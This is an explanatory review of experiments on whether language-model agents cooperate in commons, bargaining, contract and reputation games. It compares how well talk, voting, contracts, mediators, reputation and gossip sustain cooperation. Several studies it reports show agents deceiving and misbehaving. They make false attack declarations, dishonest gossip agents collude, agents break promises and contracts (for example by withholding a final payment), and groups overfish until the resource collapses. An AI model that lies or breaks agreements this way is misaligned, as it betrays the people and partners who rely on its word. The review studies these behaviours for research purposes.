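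Curvo and colleagues then mixed models to test whether one that fished sustainably could persuade one that overfished to cut back. In groups with one GPT-4o-mini and four copies of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini overfished in the first month, then cut back after the others proposed a limit of 10 tons each. All of these groups survived. With two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one group in three survived, and with three copies none did, because the first harvest did too much damage.

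Talk was less effective when the four partners were copies of GPT-4-turbo. The team reports that GPT-4o-mini also cut back with these partners, but the groups lasted only 3.7 months on average, and 69% of harvests exceeded the sustainable level.

### Newer models

Newer models generally do better, but not reliably. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran eight of them five times each in a GovSim fishery with one extra rule that an agent drops out for good if its catch and savings cannot cover its need of 7 units in a round. The agents could talk to each other. A full lake yields 50 units a round, enough for all five agents, who need 35 in total.

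| Model | Runs lasting 12 rounds (%) | Runs in which nobody starved (%) | Average survivors (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 60 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80 | 80 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80 | 60 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 60 | 3.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60 | 60 | 3.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

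Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and emptied the lake in fewer than three rounds. Mistral Large 3's groups never took more than the lake could replace, but most of their members starved. Mistral Large 3 would still score as highly as GPT-5.4 Mini on the lake's survival rate, the measure that GovSim made standard.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes another commons, in which groups of GPT-5 and o3 survived every run, while groups of o4-mini survived two of five. Players there are less tempted to take too much because they also earn a share of whatever they leave in the pool.

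A recent model can still fail badly when agents can't talk to each other. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim under this condition with Qwen3.5-35B. With a plain prompt, the resource lasted about 3 of the 12 rounds on average. Asking each agent to predict the others' harvests raised this only to about 4, and a more elaborate version of the same idea lowered it to 2. The researchers think an agent that expects the others to harvest takes this as a reason to harvest first.

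A different prompt had each agent work out whether the resource must be divided and then take its own share. With this prompt, the resource lasted about 10 rounds. Agents can therefore reach a common limit without communicating if their reasoning leads them all to the same one. Yuan and colleagues did not test a version in which agents could talk, so it is unknown how much discussion would have helped.

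### A norm adopted by vote

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, replaced open discussion with a vote. Their agents also fish from a common stock, but nobody tells them how their actions affect their earnings. In each round, an agent decides how hard to fish, may pay to punish another, and sees how some of the others are doing. Each agent then proposes a one-sentence rule, and the group votes on which to adopt. An agent starves when its savings run out, and a run counts as over when the first agent starves or the stock collapses.

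The stock *R* grows each round by *rR*(1 − *R*/*K*), where *K* is the lake's capacity. Growth peaks when the lake is half full. If *K* is 100, the peak is 5 units a round in the harsh environment (*r* = 0.2) and 15 in the rich one (*r* = 0.6).

The team first simulated agents that follow fixed rules. Altruistic groups, whose members fished less, lasted longest in the harsh environment, where fish were scarce. In the rich environment, mixed groups did best, and selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones, whose members sometimes starved because they caught too little.

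Language models reproduced part of this pattern. Each agent began with a belief such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". In the harsh environment, altruistic groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longest, while groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever their beliefs. In the rich environment, smaller models often did better with selfish beliefs. Mixed groups had no consistent advantage, perhaps because the models kept their initial beliefs instead of copying the highest earners.

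The choice of model affected survival time far more than the starting belief did. In the rich environment, model choice explained 28% of the variation, while the mix of altruists and egoists explained 2%. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o stopped at about 30 rounds.

Gupta and colleagues then removed the vote, the information about other agents' success, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, groups that could only learn from each other's success lasted 18, and groups that could only vote lasted 27. Selfish groups that could only vote lasted 38 rounds, sometimes longer than groups with both. Watching successful neighbours may teach a selfish agent to overfish. GPT-4o was an exception and lasted only 17 rounds with the vote alone.

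These results suggest that much of the benefit of talk comes from having one agreed limit that everyone can see. The vote also gives agents little chance to deceive, because they propose rules for the group without reporting or promising anything about themselves.

### Negotiating with strangers

Agents in GovSim mostly talk to copies of themselves. The Concordia contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference tested agents with unfamiliar partners. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams wrote programs that told a language model what to remember and how to reason. Every entry ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so no team could win by paying for a better one.

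The organisers used five kinds of scenario:

- **Haggling.** Merchants bargain over the price of fruit and gain only if they reach a deal.
- **Labour action.** Workers decide each day whether to strike. If enough of them do, everyone's wages rise, but a striker gives up that day's pay.
- **State formation.** The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and then have to get their own people to contribute to it.
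- **Pub coordination.** Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one.
- **Reality show.** Contestants talk, then play a prisoner's dilemma or a similar game.

Each entry played every scenario both as a resident and as a visitor. A resident controlled most of the characters and had a few strangers join them, while a visitor was in the minority and had to fit in with the strangers' habits. The teams did not know the final scenarios or partners in advance, and some of the partners were uncooperative. The organisers rescaled each score to between 0 (the lowest possible) and 1 (the highest), and ranked the entries with Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

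The average score was 0.43, and only five entries clearly beat the organisers' own "rational agent". Scores fell by 10 to 20 points in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed from the rational agent mainly in their skill at persuasion. The worst entries were poor at discouraging bad behaviour. Agents also lost track of their goals or made selfish choices.

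Some of these failures reflect the model, which was small even for 2024 and sometimes produced irrelevant text. Several teams also scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the final ones, so they may have tuned their programs too closely to the practice set. The contest is weak evidence of what current models could do, but it shows that an agent can cooperate in practice scenarios and still fail with new partners.

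### Declarations that agents did not keep

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, summer 2026) checks agents' statements against their later actions. Twenty copies of GPT-5-mini each build industry, green energy and weapons. An agent can attack a neighbour that has fewer weapons and steal its industry. Industry and weapons use up a shared biosphere, and if it runs out, everyone loses. The prompt tells the agents that green energy can restore the biosphere, but it only slows the loss.

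Each turn, agents can declare whom they will attack next, if anyone. When the prompt did not mention lying, 44% of declarations were false, compared with 65% when it told agents they were allowed to lie.

Broken promises of peace made up at most about 2% of all declarations. When agents had permission to lie, the share that named one target and attacked another doubled from 17% to 34%. Most of the other false declarations were threats that the agent did not carry out, which made up about a quarter of declarations without permission to lie and 30% with it.

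Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, which probably overstates deception. An agent may sincerely plan an attack, then drop the plan when its target builds more weapons. Asking agents privately what they intended when they made the declaration would separate lies from changes of mind. The jump to 65% is better evidence of deliberate deception, since only the permission changed.

In some runs, agents could see how truthful each neighbour had been. This reputation memory hardly changed the overall rate of false declarations, though agents broke fewer promises of peace. It still helped the group, as the biosphere ran out in 13% of runs without it and in none with it. This may be because agents became better at judging whom to believe.

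Declarations as a whole had a similar effect. The biosphere ran out in 40% of runs without them and 7% with them, but agent survival fell from 65% to 35%, and attacks rose slightly. The biosphere may have lasted longer partly because fewer agents were left to use it. The declarations were all about attacks, so the study does not show whether agents would lie about how much they plan to harvest.

### Separating agreement from deception

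Comparing groups with and without talk, as in GovSim, shows only the net effect of talk. Talk could help honest agents a lot and liars a little, and the result would look the same as if nobody had lied.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) comes closer to separating the two by varying who can hear a message and by measuring deception. Average cooperation was 59% without talk, 92% when agents could talk in public, and 70% when they could only talk in private. Grok's cooperation rose from 4.5% without talk to 95% with it. Gemini cooperated less with private messages (31.5%) than with none (55.5%), which the paper attributes to side deals and unenforceable promises. Qwen reached only 62% with every channel open. About a fifth of its behaviour counted as deceptive in that condition, and a third did when all talk was public, so making talk public does not by itself prevent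 deception.

Borah tested false information about the resource itself. In one game, a "king" moves after three "peasants" and may take everything that is left. In another, the king also announces the size of the pool, truthfully or not, and the peasants see only that announcement. GPT-4o groups survived all five runs of the first game and three of the second, while o3 groups survived two of the first and one of the second. The other four models in the main comparison failed every run of both games, so the king's power caused most of the failures even without lies. The second game also prevents the peasants from seeing the pool themselves, which could hurt them even if the king were honest.

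A message might make play more stable regardless of what it says. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the message's strategic content, the presence of any text, and the sender's identity as separate possible causes of stability.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) prompts some agents to be honest and others to be deceptive. Honest agents used messages to announce their plans and recover from accidental defections, while deceptive agents used them to excuse taking more. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a deceived player could stop cooperating with the liar, and deception disappeared. In a public goods game, players could not exclude the liar from the common pool, so the liar kept the benefit of free-riding.

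## Rules that make cooperation pay

Messages don't change a game's payoffs, so an agent that only wants points can promise to cooperate and then defect. Rule changes such as costly punishment and small bonuses for sharing can make cooperation earn such an agent the most points. Tewolde and colleagues compared four other changes: repeating the game, showing players each other's past behaviour, letting them delegate their decision to a mediator, and letting them sign a contract. They told every model to maximise its own points, so cooperation in their games does not depend on generosity.

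### How three of the rules change the incentives

The examples below use the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

Suppose the players repeat this game with a continuation probability of δ, and both play grim trigger, defecting for good once anyone has defected. A player who keeps cooperating expects 2 points now, 2δ from the next round, 2δ² from the one after, and so on, for a total of 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 now and an expected total of δ/(1 − δ) from later rounds. Cooperating pays at least as much when

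2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 1/2

The comparison is the same in every round because the expected number of remaining rounds never changes. The threat is credible because the best reply to permanent defection is to defect.

A mediator plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan both players know in advance. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. The table gives a player's payoff from each choice.

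| Player's choice | Partner delegates | Partner defects | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating never gives a player a lower payoff than defecting, and it gives a higher one if the partner also delegates. This holds because the mediator cooperates when both players delegate but defects for a player who delegates alone. If it cooperated in both cases, a defector could exploit anyone who delegated.

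A contract adds payments between the players. Suppose both sign one that makes a lone defector pay *t* points to the cooperator:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
| **A defects** | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. Against a defector, A gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If *t* is more than 1, cooperating is better in both cases, so it is the dominant strategy. When both players cooperate, neither makes the payment.

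Mutual defection is still an equilibrium under all three rules. In the repeated game, nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who always defects. If the partner won't delegate, delegating earns no more than defecting. If the partner won't sign the contract, a player's own signature has no effect.

### Reputation among changing partners

Reputation systems are meant for agents that change partners every round. A player who defects is unlikely to face retaliation from the same partner, but later partners can see the player's record and refuse to cooperate.

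First-order information covers only what a partner, B, did. If B's record shows a defection, other players cannot tell whether B was exploiting a cooperative player or punishing one who exploits others. A selfish player then has a reason not to punish anyone, because punishing damages its own record. Higher-order information adds how B's past partners had behaved, and how their partners had behaved before that. With it, players can follow a rule in which everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting on a partner in good standing, so punishing a partner in bad standing does not damage the punisher's reputation.

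Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repetition and this fuller form of reputation can all sustain full cooperation in equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller form of reputation do so only if the game is likely enough to continue after each round. For first-order reputation, they prove a weaker result, in which the threat to punish need not be credible.

### Four dilemmas and six models

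The researchers tested the rules in the prisoner's dilemma above and in three other games. In a public goods game, three players each keep or contribute 1 point, and the program multiplies the pool by 1.5.

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. If they differ, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Two players who both name 5 get 5 each, but either could get 6 by naming 4 instead. Each player can keep gaining by naming one less than the other until both reach 2, so two selfish players end up with 2 points each.

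In the trust game, a trustee holds $1 of an investor's money, and the investor decides whether to hand over another $4. The trustee's business quadruples the money it receives. Without knowing the investor's decision, the trustee chooses whether to split the proceeds or keep them. If the investor hands over the $4 and the trustee splits, each gets $10. If the trustee keeps everything instead, the trustee gets $20 and the investor gets nothing. Keeping the proceeds always earns the trustee more, so an investor who foresees this holds on to the $4, and the trustee ends with the $4 made from the original $1.

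The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They played each other in every possible combination, three times each. The prompt used neutral labels for the actions, and each model answered with a probability for each action.

In the repeated and reputation games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and models could see the last three rounds. The calculation above gives a minimum chance of 50% for the public goods game, 25% for the traveller's dilemma and 62.5% for the trust game, so 80% is enough in all four games.

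Each model designed a contract or mediator, and then all the models voted for every proposal they approved of. The program picked the proposal with the most votes, breaking ties at random. The models then decided whether to sign the winning contract or delegate to the winning mediator. A contract took effect only if everyone signed.

### What the rules recovered

Without any of these rules, the five newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time.

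The table gives average payoffs for all six models, scaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
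| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The wide spread surprised the researchers, because in theory most of these rules can support full cooperation through simple strategies. One explanation is that the rules differ in how much a player has to assume about the others. Under a well-designed contract that everyone has signed, cooperating is best whatever the others do. Delegating benefits a player only if the partner also delegates, and cooperating in a repeated game does so only if the partner reciprocates. With reputation, the reward depends on strangers reading the player's record and responding to it correctly.

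The size of the incentive explains much less. Repetition can sustain cooperation at a lower continuation probability in the traveller's dilemma than in the other games, yet it recovered only 0.36 there. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of that game and of the public goods game, before anyone had given them a reason to retaliate. Also, the pair's total payoff in the traveller's dilemma is always twice the lower number named, so if one player names 2, the pair gets only 4 whatever the other names.

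The trust-game scores probably overstate cooperation. An investment raises the pair's total from 8 to 20 whether or not the trustee shares, so the score measures only how often investors invest. They did so 67% of the time under simple reputation, but some trustees may have kept everything.

Some players can also lose out even when the average payoff is high. Under contracts in the public goods game, the players' combined payoff came close to the maximum, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes. Its losses went to other players, who averaged up to 1.78. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. However, with only three runs per combination, the standard error on Claude's average is 0.62, so one or two badly designed contracts could explain the low result. The averages over all models and games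 are much more reliable.

### Designing and accepting the rules

Most of the mediators and contracts the models proposed would have worked. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89% of the mediators made delegating an equilibrium. The share was about 22% lower in the other two games, mainly because of poor designs by GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-30B. For contracts, 94% of those for the public goods game and 81% of those for the prisoner's dilemma made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. The trust game was harder to write contracts for, and 83% of Claude's succeeded, compared with 50 to 67% for the other models.

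Because players voted, one good design could be enough for the whole group. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90% of the time, and players accepted the winning contract even more often.

Mediators did worse than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o scored 0.24 under mediation, compared with about 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still picked at random, to "stay unpredictable". The gap between the two rules would probably be smaller among more capable models.

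GPT-5.2 sorted the models' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. Under every rule, the most common were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. Hardly any model mentioned trust or the group's welfare when no rule was in place. Models often cited trust and their influence on the partner's later moves under repetition and reputation, but rarely under mediation or contracts. The models therefore seem to have cooperated because they saw that cooperating would earn them more points. However, the prompt included an instruction to maximise their own points, so some of these justifications may only repeat it.

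### Why reputation helped so little

Models often defected before their partners could build a good record, and a good record did not help much. In the first round of the reputation games, every model except the two Gemini versions free-rode in the public goods game and undercut in the traveller's dilemma 50 to 100% of the time. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no history. When a partner had just defected, they defected 80 to 100% of the time. They mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of their explanations in the reputation games.

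Fuller records did not help, although in theory they should make punishment safer. The prompt presented them as a nested list of partners, partners' partners and so on, which is hard to follow. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way they worded it, did more harm than good. Harm is less certain in light of their follow-up tests, which ran the prisoner's dilemma with five combinations of continuation probability and history length. Averaged over these, models cooperated 44% of the time with both simple and fuller records. Most of the overall gap between the two kinds of record comes from the trust game.

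In the follow-up tests, agents also cooperated more when future rounds were less likely. With simple reputation in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was 54% at a continuation probability of 0.7, 41% at 0.8 and 32% at 0.9. A selfish player should instead cooperate more when the game is likely to continue, because a good reputation is then worth more. With fuller reputation, the pattern was less regular (47%, 36% and 41%).

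The scoring method may have produced this result. The program always ran 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight, to reflect the chance that the game would have ended by then. The first three rounds make up about 66% of the score at a continuation probability of 0.7 but 34% at 0.9. If cooperation declines as the rounds go on, the score will be higher at 0.7 even if the models behave identically. Cooperation declined less under Repetition, which showed no such trend. Comparing the same round across the three settings would show whether the models really cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue.

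### Gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) got much better results from reputation by letting agents gossip. In their donation game, a donor can give up an amount *c* so that another agent gains a larger amount *b*. The two then switch roles and change partners, and no pair meets twice. Each agent aims to maximise its own long-term payoff.

Suppose agents help only those who have never refused to donate. A donor who pays *c* now can expect to receive *b* in the next round. If a point in the next round is worth γ points now, donating pays when

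γ*b* ≥ *c*, or γ ≥ *c*/*b*

This works only if agents learn what the others did, so after each donation decision, the recipient sends a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Recipients can lie, and universal defection is still an equilibrium if everyone ignores the messages.

The table gives cooperation rates when the game had no known end and γ was 0.99, averaged over five runs.

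| Model | Without gossip (%) | With gossip (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 |

The three lowest results with gossip varied a lot between runs, with standard errors of 16 to 24 points. The runs were also short, with about four donation decisions per agent.

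Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate when it benefits them and defect when it doesn't, while other models sometimes cooperate even against their own interest. When the last round was known, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, while some of the others kept cooperating. This supports the view that reasoning does not make models less cooperative in general. However, the team counts the Instruct versions of Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B as reasoning models, and other researchers classify this version of Kimi-K2 as a non-reasoning model. Only o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode are clearly reasoning models.

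In these games, agents cooperated more when the future mattered more, as theory predicts. This did not happen in the reputation tests described above. Zhu and colleagues counted every round equally, so their result does not have the same weighting problem.

The content of the messages seems to matter. When the team replaced them with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told what the numbers meant. Even then, several models did worse. Agents who read a message such as a complaint learn both what happened and how to judge it. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, each model had to judge for itself from the records whether a past defection was justified. But their games also mixed six models, while the agents in each gossip group all used the same model, which makes it easier for them to judge behaviour in the same way. A test of gossip in mixed groups would separate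 the two explanations.

Dishonest agents did limited damage in a test that added two agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the colluders because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

### When nobody enforces the agreement

The strong results for contracts and mediators assume that payments happen automatically and that the mediator always follows its plan. Two recent studies tested what happens when agents can break their agreements.

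In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of its colour, and each player starts with chips of only one colour. Players can promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves. They failed to keep 32% of these promises, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures were not deliberate, because a player could run out of chips.

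When a program enforced the pair's promises, their joint score rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted during the game, could be worse than no contract. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal 79% of the time with program-enforced contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with ordinary-language ones. The agents seem to have relied too much on the ordinary-language contracts and made fewer additional deals, even though these contracts on average did not cover all the chips they needed.

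*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studied contracts that nobody enforces. A customer pays a supplier in instalments for several weeks of catering, and each side can stop paying or delivering at any time. The researchers told Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol to maximise their own payoff and paired them with a program that kept the contract as long as the other side did. The models broke the contract first in 16 to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

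GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest breach rate, as a customer. It usually withheld the final payment after receiving all the goods, much like an agent that defects in a known last round. This earned it only about 6% more than a customer who kept the contract. Making the contract easier to fulfil did not reduce breaches. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut breach rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but also lowered their own payoffs. Telling them they would meet the same partner again works like repetition, by giving a selfish agent something to lose.

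### Agents that read each other's strategies

Agents might also cooperate without an enforcer if they can read each other's strategies before they play. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's code and then chooses a move. One such program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 2 points each in the prisoner's dilemma. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1 point, so neither gains by switching. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

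A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will not cooperate if a single variable name differs. Other programs can be more flexible, but they do not guarantee cooperation either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses a small library of programs for the prisoner's dilemma. Some equilibria produce mutual cooperation every time, while in another the probability of mutual cooperation is 11/18.

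Language models could make such games more practical by predicting what unfamiliar code will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden and 84% of the time when random strings replaced every name in the code.

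The researchers then had copies of Kimi-K2 write programs to play each other and revise them over ten stages after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit their opponents but did not earn substantially more than them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and often ended up as versions of tit-for-tat. Programs analysed the opponent's code much less after the first stage, so ordinary reciprocity may explain much of the later cooperation.

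*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used strategies written in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, reads the recipient's strategy, then either splits 60 units equally or takes them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided which choice the dictator's strategy implied. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

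Each extra unit is worth less than the one before. When the dictator shares, it loses 0.68 points and the recipient gains 3.43, so receiving one share makes up for giving five. The winning strategy, Mirror, shared only with recipients who would share with it, and scored 59.1. A strategy that always shared came second to last with 48.1, because some of the others took advantage of it. The selfish strategy came last with 40.4. It took everything in all nine of its turns as dictator, but only the strategy that always shared gave it anything in return.

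The ranking depends on which strategies take part. Seven of the nine strategies shared with some recipients and not others, so a selfish entrant had few players to exploit. If every other player is selfish, no strategy earns more than selfishness, so universal selfishness is again a Nash equilibrium. Glass argues that authors who are unsure which strategies they will face should still avoid the selfish one, because another strategy in the set never does worse and sometimes does better.

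The results also depend on the model that interprets the strategies. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, each shares only if the other would, so mutual sharing and mutual taking both fit the text. Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, so the choice was not specific to one model. But the models were judging other people's strategies and had no points at stake. An agent playing for its principal would have reason to read an ambiguous strategy in its own favour.

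## What happens when payoffs decide which agents are copied or trained

Payoffs can change which agents people use. If an assistant that takes more than its share earns more for its user, other users may switch to it, and once most have switched, everyone can end up worse off. Developers can cause a similar shift by training a model on its own payoff.

### How copying shifts a population

Willis and colleagues simulate 512 users, each of whom has picked a model and told it to be either collective or selfish. Each generation has four steps:

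1. The program puts the users' agents into random groups until every agent has played four games.
2. It adds up each user's points and rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1.
3. Each user looks at one other user, chosen at random, and may copy that user's model and instruction.
4. Each user's model has a 0.25% chance of changing at random, and so does the instruction.

The chance of copying in step 3 rises with the gap between the two payoffs:

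chance of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other user's payoff − own payoff)))

The parameter β sets how strongly users respond to the payoff gap, and it is 1 in the main simulations. With β at 1, a user has a 50% chance of copying someone with the same payoff, a 62% chance if the other user scored 0.5 more, and a 38% chance if the other user scored 0.5 less.

Suppose half of the 512 users chose the collective instruction and scored 0.4, while the other half chose the selfish one and scored 0.6. A collective user who looks at a selfish one switches 55% of the time, and a selfish user who looks at a collective one switches 45% of the time. On average, about 71 users become selfish and 58 become collective in one generation, a net gain of about 13 for the selfish side. The simulations run for 2,000 generations, long enough for small gains like this to change the population dramatically.

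### Strategies written as code

Most experiments described so far ask a model for every move. Willis and colleagues instead ask a model to write a whole strategy in plain English and then translate it into a short computer program. Hundreds of these programs can play one another with little computation, and a developer can read a program before using it.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per instruction for the public goods, collective-risk and common-pool games, or 9,216 in all. Each game lasts 20 rounds, and players learn only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

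The team tested the instructions' effect by running every strategy against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a four-player, seven-round game. Each pair of percentages below lists the cooperation rate under the collective instruction first, then the rate under the selfish one.

| Model | Public goods (%) | Collective risk (%) | Common pool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 / 8 | 79 / 19 | 51 / 28 |
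| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39 / 14 | 70 / 22 | 33 / 12 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67 / 9 | 91 / 24 | 67 / 15 |

The models understood the instructions but interpreted them differently. In the public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies were closest to a rule that cooperates only if all three opponents cooperated in the previous round. The other two models' collective strategies were closer to a rule that cooperates if at least one opponent did.

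The wording of the instructions also affected the strategies. Each instruction had four versions, and the collective one used "altruistic", "benevolent", "prosocial" or "collective". In the common-pool game, the strategies that all three models wrote under "collective" were closer to their selfish strategies than to those they wrote under the other three words.

### Welfare as the selfish share grows

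Willis and colleagues then mixed each model's collective and selfish strategies in groups of 4 to 256 players. Welfare fell as the selfish share grew, but the turning points differed.

In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude and GPT once about 60% of strategies were selfish. Gemini's groups did fairly well even when every strategy was selfish, because many of its selfish strategies start by cooperating. Groups made up mostly of GPT's selfish strategies got nearly the lowest possible total. A typical selfish strategy from GPT starts by defecting and stops cooperating for good after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the other players cooperated, so nobody ever cooperates if every player uses it.

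In the collective-risk game, only half of the players need to contribute, so groups did best when about half of their strategies were selfish. With fewer selfish strategies, more players contributed than necessary. Claude's groups still did well with about 60% selfish strategies, compared with 55% for GPT's and 50% for Gemini's.

In the common-pool game, Gemini's groups of four preserved the stock well with any mix of strategies. In groups of 64, even its collective strategies reached only half of the possible welfare. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every group size. A four-player test would therefore have ranked the three models wrongly for a large deployment.

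### Selection in groups of 4 and 64

The next table shows where the population ended up when users copied one another. The figures are averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 (%) | 65 | 57 | 91 |
| Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 (%) | 4 | 23 | 15 |
| Collective users, groups of 4 (%) | 40 | 18 | 56 |
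| Collective users, groups of 64 (%) | 11 | 9 | 19 |

In groups of 64, selfish users took over in all three games. GPT-5.4 Mini with the selfish instruction was the most common choice in the public goods game (65% of users) and the collective-risk game (80%). The 23% welfare in the collective-risk game is as bad as the lower figures in the other two games, because a group in which nobody ever pays scores 24%. Such a group scores above the minimum because the worst outcome in that game is for players to pay and narrowly miss the threshold.

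A selfish majority did not always ruin the group. When the team raised β to 4, making users respond more strongly to payoffs, 88% of users in common-pool groups of four ended up selfish, yet welfare rose to 94%. Nearly all of them had chosen Gemini, whose selfish strategies conserve the stock in small groups. Welfare depends on how a strategy plays, which can be only roughly predicted from the instruction behind it.

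The simulation leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and any way for agents to communicate or build a reputation. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as a sign of where imitation pushes a population, not as a forecast of how fast it would get there.

### Why small groups protect cooperation

Willis and colleagues think small groups probably help through group selection, in which the habits of successful groups spread. If half of all users are collective, a collective user in a group of four has a one-in-eight chance of being grouped with three other collective users. Those groups do very well and attract imitators, which can make up for what collective users lose in mixed groups. In a group of 64, the chance that everyone is collective is practically zero.

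One of the team's checks casts doubt on this explanation. If lucky groupings sustain cooperation, cooperation should weaken when each user plays more games per generation, because good and bad luck then average out. But raising the number of games from 4 to 16 hardly changed the results. In groups of four, welfare was 63%, 57% and 90% in the three games.

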